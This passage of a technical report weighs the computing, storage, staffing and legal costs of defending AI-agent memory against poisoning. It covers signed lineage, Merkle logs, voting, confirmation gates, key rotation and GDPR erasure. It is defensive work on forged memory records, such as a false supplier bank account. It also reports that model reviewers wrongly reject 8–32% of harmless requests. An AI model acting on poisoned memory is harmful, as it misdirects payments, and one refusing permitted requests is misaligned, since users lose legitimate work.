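A model call takes thousands of times as long as a signature, and waiting for a person takes longer still. An operator who wants to reduce overhead should therefore look first at how often a control calls a model or interrupts someone.

### Tags, signatures and proofs

Checking a keyed tag takes less than a microsecond, according to Sharma. *MemLineage*, which signs each record and tracks its sources, is slower. The table gives its median times on a single processor core.

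| Operation | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Sign a record | 27.5 |
| Append an entry to the Merkle log | 3.7 |
| Work out a trust level from eight parents | 1.0 |
| Full write, including the steps above and other bookkeeping | 213.6 |
| Verify a stored record | 81.9 |
| Check and label eight retrieved records | 717.8 |
| Produce an inclusion proof, 16 entries in the log | 16.4 |
| Produce an inclusion proof, 256 entries in the log | 298.7 |

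A full write and a read of eight records together take 0.93 milliseconds. A typical model call takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, according to the paper, so Ana would not notice the difference.

Signing accounts for only 13% of the time a write takes, although the paper identifies it as the main overhead. About 175 of the 214 microseconds go on auxiliary work such as generating identifiers and encoding the record again. Using one signature for a whole batch of writes, as the paper proposes, would therefore save little time.

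The proof times are more worrying because they grow almost linearly with the log, rising 18-fold between the two tests while the log grew 16-fold. The paper attributes the rise to the number of levels in the tree, but that number only doubles, from four to eight, so the time should roughly double too. The code most likely hashes the whole log again for every proof. Two measurements are too few to confirm this, but if the trend continued, one proof from a log of a million entries would take about 1.2 seconds. Storing the tree's inner hashes would avoid the problem.

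The 718-microsecond read time probably excludes these inclusion proofs. Eight signature checks account for about 646 microseconds, which leaves about 72, and a single proof from the larger log would take 299. *MemLineage*'s design calls for an inclusion check on every retrieved record, so a real read could take several times the figure in the table.

### Extra model calls

Sharma's vote over random subsets of records needs five answers and five judgements, so it makes ten model calls instead of one. If the harness requests the five answers in parallel and then the five judgements in parallel, the user waits about twice as long as usual.

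Sharma puts the cost at roughly $0.001 per question with Claude Haiku. But he also reports spending about $2 on 3,160 calls, which is about $0.006 per question at ten calls per question. Either amount is trivial compared with the value of an invoice, but a million routine questions a day would cost between $1,000 and $6,300 daily.

Stronger protection requires more calls. With seven answers, the vote needs 14 calls and the calculated limit on attack success falls from 10.4% to 7.1%. With eleven answers, it needs 22 calls and the limit falls to 3.4%. Sharma calculated these limits but did not test either setting.

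Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85% under voting, but the drop may amount to only one more wrong answer. Sharma ran 80 trials on ordinary questions across four setups, so each setup had 20 questions if he divided them evenly.

*MemLineage* has an optional judge that scores how much each source influenced a new record. The judge adds one call to a small model for every write, even though no sensitive action will ever depend on many of the records. Giving every source a weight of 1 avoids these calls but makes more records untrusted.

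In *PerMIT*, each search of untrusted memory can take several model calls, because the reader works in a capped number of rounds and uses additional calls for oversized records. An ordinary similarity search needs only an embedding of the question and a lookup. If a model also reviews the values at the gate, each confirmation adds another call.

### Confirmations

In *PerMIT*, the gate requested a decision 98 to 125 times during 120 harmless checks, or 0.82 to 1.04 times per check, across three agent models each paired with three model reviewers. The reviewers wrongly rejected 8.2% to 32.2% of these requests. The checks came from a benchmark of email and memory tasks, so the rate in a purchasing department could be quite different.

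The researchers did not measure how long people take to decide. If Ana gives the assistant 20 tasks a day, each task produces one request, and she spends ten seconds on each request, she loses a little over three minutes a day. In a company with 1,000 such users, the total is about 56 hours a day, which would not appear in the IT budget. Ten seconds is barely enough time to read an account number, and too little to find the contract and compare the two.

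In *PerMIT*'s simulation of 120 users and 122 shared entries, reusing other people's confirmations saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. Raising the required endorsements from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and cut the calculated risk of promoting a harmful entry by a factor of 58.

The total effort looks worse in the test with live agents. As the group grew from 24 to 90 agents, reviews per agent stayed roughly level at about 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell somewhat with the other two models. With Sonnet, the number of shared entries grew from 7 to 48. At 14.27 reviews each, 90 agents make 1,284 reviews, or about 27 for each entry kept. At two minutes a review, that would take people 43 hours. Having one steward approve each fact once is far less work for a company, but the safety of the result then depends on that person's judgement.

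### An illustrative daily budget

The next table applies these figures to a large service that makes 500,000 memory writes a day. The volumes, file sizes and review time are assumptions. The processing times come from *MemLineage*. The 500 alerts are the false alarms calculated earlier for a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of writes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and saving records | 214 microseconds per write | 107 seconds on one core |
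| Checking records before use | 1 million prompts with eight records each | 12 minutes on one core |
| Write events | 1 kB each | 0.5 GB |
| Saved sources | One write in ten comes from a page of 100 kB | 5 GB |
| Lineage judge | One call per write | 500,000 small-model calls |
| Voting on every question | 1 million questions | 9 million extra model calls |
| Reviewing alerts | 500 alerts at two minutes each | 17 staff hours |

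Signing takes only 14 of the 107 seconds. Even if the peak rate were ten times the average, the full write path would use about 1% of one core.

The events add up to about 180 GB a year, which is modest for a service of this size. Saved copies of web pages take ten times as much space, so the operator could choose to save a page only when a record made from it contains something important, such as a bank account. But then an investigator who examines a harmless-looking record months later will find that it has no saved source.

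The 17 hours of work each day would take more than two people's full working day, every day of the week. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would save about 15 of those hours, while making the cryptography twice as fast would save under a minute of computing on writes and six minutes on reads.

The alternative to a detector is to check every new or changed bank account against a contract, which is practical only if software does it. At two minutes each, checking the assumed 2,000 such writes a day by hand would take 67 hours. The company therefore needs a machine-readable supplier register and someone to keep it correct.

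### Keeping and replacing keys

Sharma advises keeping the key in a secrets manager or a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it. The harness then has to send each record to another service to get a tag. A network round trip usually takes longer than computing the tag, and *MemLineage*'s timings do not include one. The harness can limit the delay by sending several records per request.

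An attacker who takes over the harness can still ask the service to tag false records, even without seeing the key. The service should therefore keep its own log of requests and refuse unusual volumes.

Operators replace keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Sharma recommends replacing them every 30 to 90 days, or at least every seven days to limit the damage if an attacker compromises the signing service. But in his design, each replacement invalidates every earlier memory. The assistant would forget Ana's preferences and Ben's warehouse each time. R1 would also fail its check, so a harness that blocks payments when a rule is missing would stop paying suppliers until the operator re-entered it.

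None of this loss is necessary. The harness can store a key identifier with each record and replace the key in four steps.

1. The signing service creates key 2 and uses it for all new records.
2. When the harness reads an older record, the service finds key 1 by its identifier and uses it only to check the tag.
3. A background job checks each old record with key 1 and, if the tag is valid, computes a new tag with key 2.
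4. When no records depend on key 1, the operator destroys it.

Without the check in step 3, forged records would get genuine tags. Checking and re-signing 50 million records with Ed25519 would take about 90 minutes on one core at *MemLineage*'s speeds, plus the time to read and write the database.

Steps 3 and 4 matter most for keyed tags, since anyone who obtains the old key while the service still accepts it can forge records that look old. With signatures, the operator can destroy the old private key immediately and keep the public key. *MemLineage* makes key replacement a separate command and rejects a second registration of the same principal, so nobody can attach an existing identity to a different key by registering it again. The registry would have to keep the old public key, or earlier signatures would fail verification.

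If somebody has stolen the key, a valid old tag doesn't show that a record is authentic. The operator then needs a log root from before the theft, stored outside the server, and should re-sign only records with log entries covered by that root. Records written after that root need a separate review.

### Append-only logs and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, such as data the law requires the company to keep. An append-only log conflicts with this right because it is designed to prevent deletion.

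Ana's old note contains a courier's home address. If the courier asks the company to erase the address, the company has to do more than delete the note from the store. The address may also be in an earlier version of the record, the write log, the saved conversation, an embedding, a backup or a summary.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the guidance calls for separate memories for different users and purposes, strict retention periods, and support for access, correction and erasure. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* adds that these rights can extend to logs, and that excessive logging also creates risks. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and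 data protection* points out that companies also need to know which outside providers hold memories or logs with personal data. A company that streams every change in a hosted memory service to its own account has therefore created a second copy that it must be able to erase.

The closest official guidance on append-only records concerns blockchains, which are shared logs that many parties hold at once. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. When it published the draft, the EDPB (2025) advised against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. In the draft, the EDPB accepted that deletion might be "technically impracticable", according to PPC Land's *European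 data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*. But it expected companies to plan for this from the start so that they can effectively anonymise the stored data on request, according to heise online's *Right to erasure*.

A company that runs its own log has a weaker excuse for failing to erase data than a member of a blockchain, because it can rebuild the log without anyone else's agreement. But rebuilding would break every proof against an earlier root, so it is better to design the log so that data can always be erased without rebuilding it.

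**Keep the content out of the log.** The draft guidelines recommended this approach, with only hashes or similar references on the chain, according to 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025). Since guessing can recover an address from a plain hash, as with the account number in R3, the harness can instead log

H(r ‖ text)

where r is a long random value stored with the record. Once the harness has deleted both r and the text, nobody can test guesses against the hash. The hashes in *MemLineage*'s log have a similar effect, because the signature behind each one covers a random value. This works only if no backup still holds the deleted record.

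A write event can still identify a person when its text is hidden. The event for R3 shows that Ana was working in session 2093 at a certain time. The harness can replace her name with a random identifier and keep the table of names elsewhere, but the event stays linked to her for as long as that table exists. Tombstones also need care, because a reason such as "courier moved out of 14 Mill Lane" would put the address in the log permanently.

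The harness can encrypt each user's text with that user's own key, and the log can then contain the encrypted text. To erase the text, the operator destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in old backups. This suits the case where Ana leaves the company. It does not help the courier, who is not a user and has no key. His address is encrypted with Ana's key, so destroying that key to erase it would also erase everything else she saved.

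Giving each record its own key solves this, but it adds 500,000 new keys a day in the example. At 32 bytes each, they take up only 16 MB. The operator has to back them up, because losing a key means losing the record. If the operator deletes a key to erase a record but forgets a backup of that key, the record can still be read. Summaries in another user's scope have different keys, so the operator still needs lineage to find them.

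Both methods leave open whether the remaining data is still personal data. According to 2B Advice, the draft guidelines warned that encrypted or hashed data can still count as personal data. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* notes that the final version gives no further guidance on when encryption or hashing amounts to effective anonymisation. Deleting the text and the random value is the safer choice where the company can do it, because it leaves less data whose legal status could be disputed.

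Slaughter and May also report that, under the final guidelines, correcting data may sometimes require erasing it. A log that keeps the courier's wrong address readable and adds the right one below it may therefore not be enough.

The log has to be kept for longer than a slow attack lasts. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a few months and only random identifiers and protected hashes after that. The operator should record the reason for each retention period before anyone asks for it.

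### Duplicated records and lost learning

Separate memories make erasure easier because the operator knows where to look for each user's records, but they also store the same fact many times. Suppose 1,000 users each have their own copies of 200 facts about suppliers, and each copy takes up 13 kB, mostly for an embedding of 3,072 numbers. The copies use 2.6 GB, against 2.6 MB for one shared set. Storage at this scale costs little, but corrections take more work. When the supplier Northgate changes its bank, 1,000 copies are out of date, and each user may have to confirm the new account number.

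The greater loss is that one user's agent cannot learn from another's. In *PerMIT*'s telephone support tasks, sharing helped mainly with picture message problems, which were also the main subject of the shared entries. A company therefore loses more by keeping its users' memories separate if those users keep running into the same problems.

An operator can recover part of the loss by writing the common knowledge into system memory. *PerMIT* compared the entries built by 90 agents with a manual written by experts, measuring the average share of each task completed.

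| Model | No shared knowledge | Expert manual | Agents' shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79% | 74% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 96% | 98% | 97% |

For Sonnet, the manual worked about as well as the shared entries, without the risk of letting agents write to a common store. Kimi scored lower with the manual than with no help, so a company should test a manual with its own model before making it system memory.

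### Costs side by side

The table compares the main controls, using measured figures where they exist and the assumptions of the daily budget elsewhere.

| Control | Computing | Storage | People's time | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed tags | Under 1 microsecond per check, plus any call to a key service | 32 bytes per record | Key custody and replacement | No loss measured |
| Merkle log | 4 microseconds per entry, with proofs that can be slow if badly implemented | A few hashes per entry | Comparing roots, handling erasure requests | No direct loss |
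| Write and read logs | One more database write per event | 0.5 GB a day for writes, 5 GB with saved pages | Investigations, erasure requests | No direct loss |
| Signed lineage with a gate | 214 microseconds per write, plus a model call if a judge sets the weights | A signature and a list of parents per record | Labelling trusted sources | Some legitimate actions blocked, and many more with blanket tainting |
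| Detection of suspicious writes | From simple arithmetic to a model call per check | Small | 17 hours a day for 500 alerts | Good records held back by false alarms |
| Separate user memories | A filter on each search | One copy per user | Repeated corrections | Users cannot learn from each other |
| Confirmation before use | One or more model calls per search of untrusted memory | A copy of each approved value | About one request per task | 8–32% of harmless requests rejected by model reviewers |
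| Voting | Ten model calls instead of one | None | None | Accuracy down from 90% to 85% |
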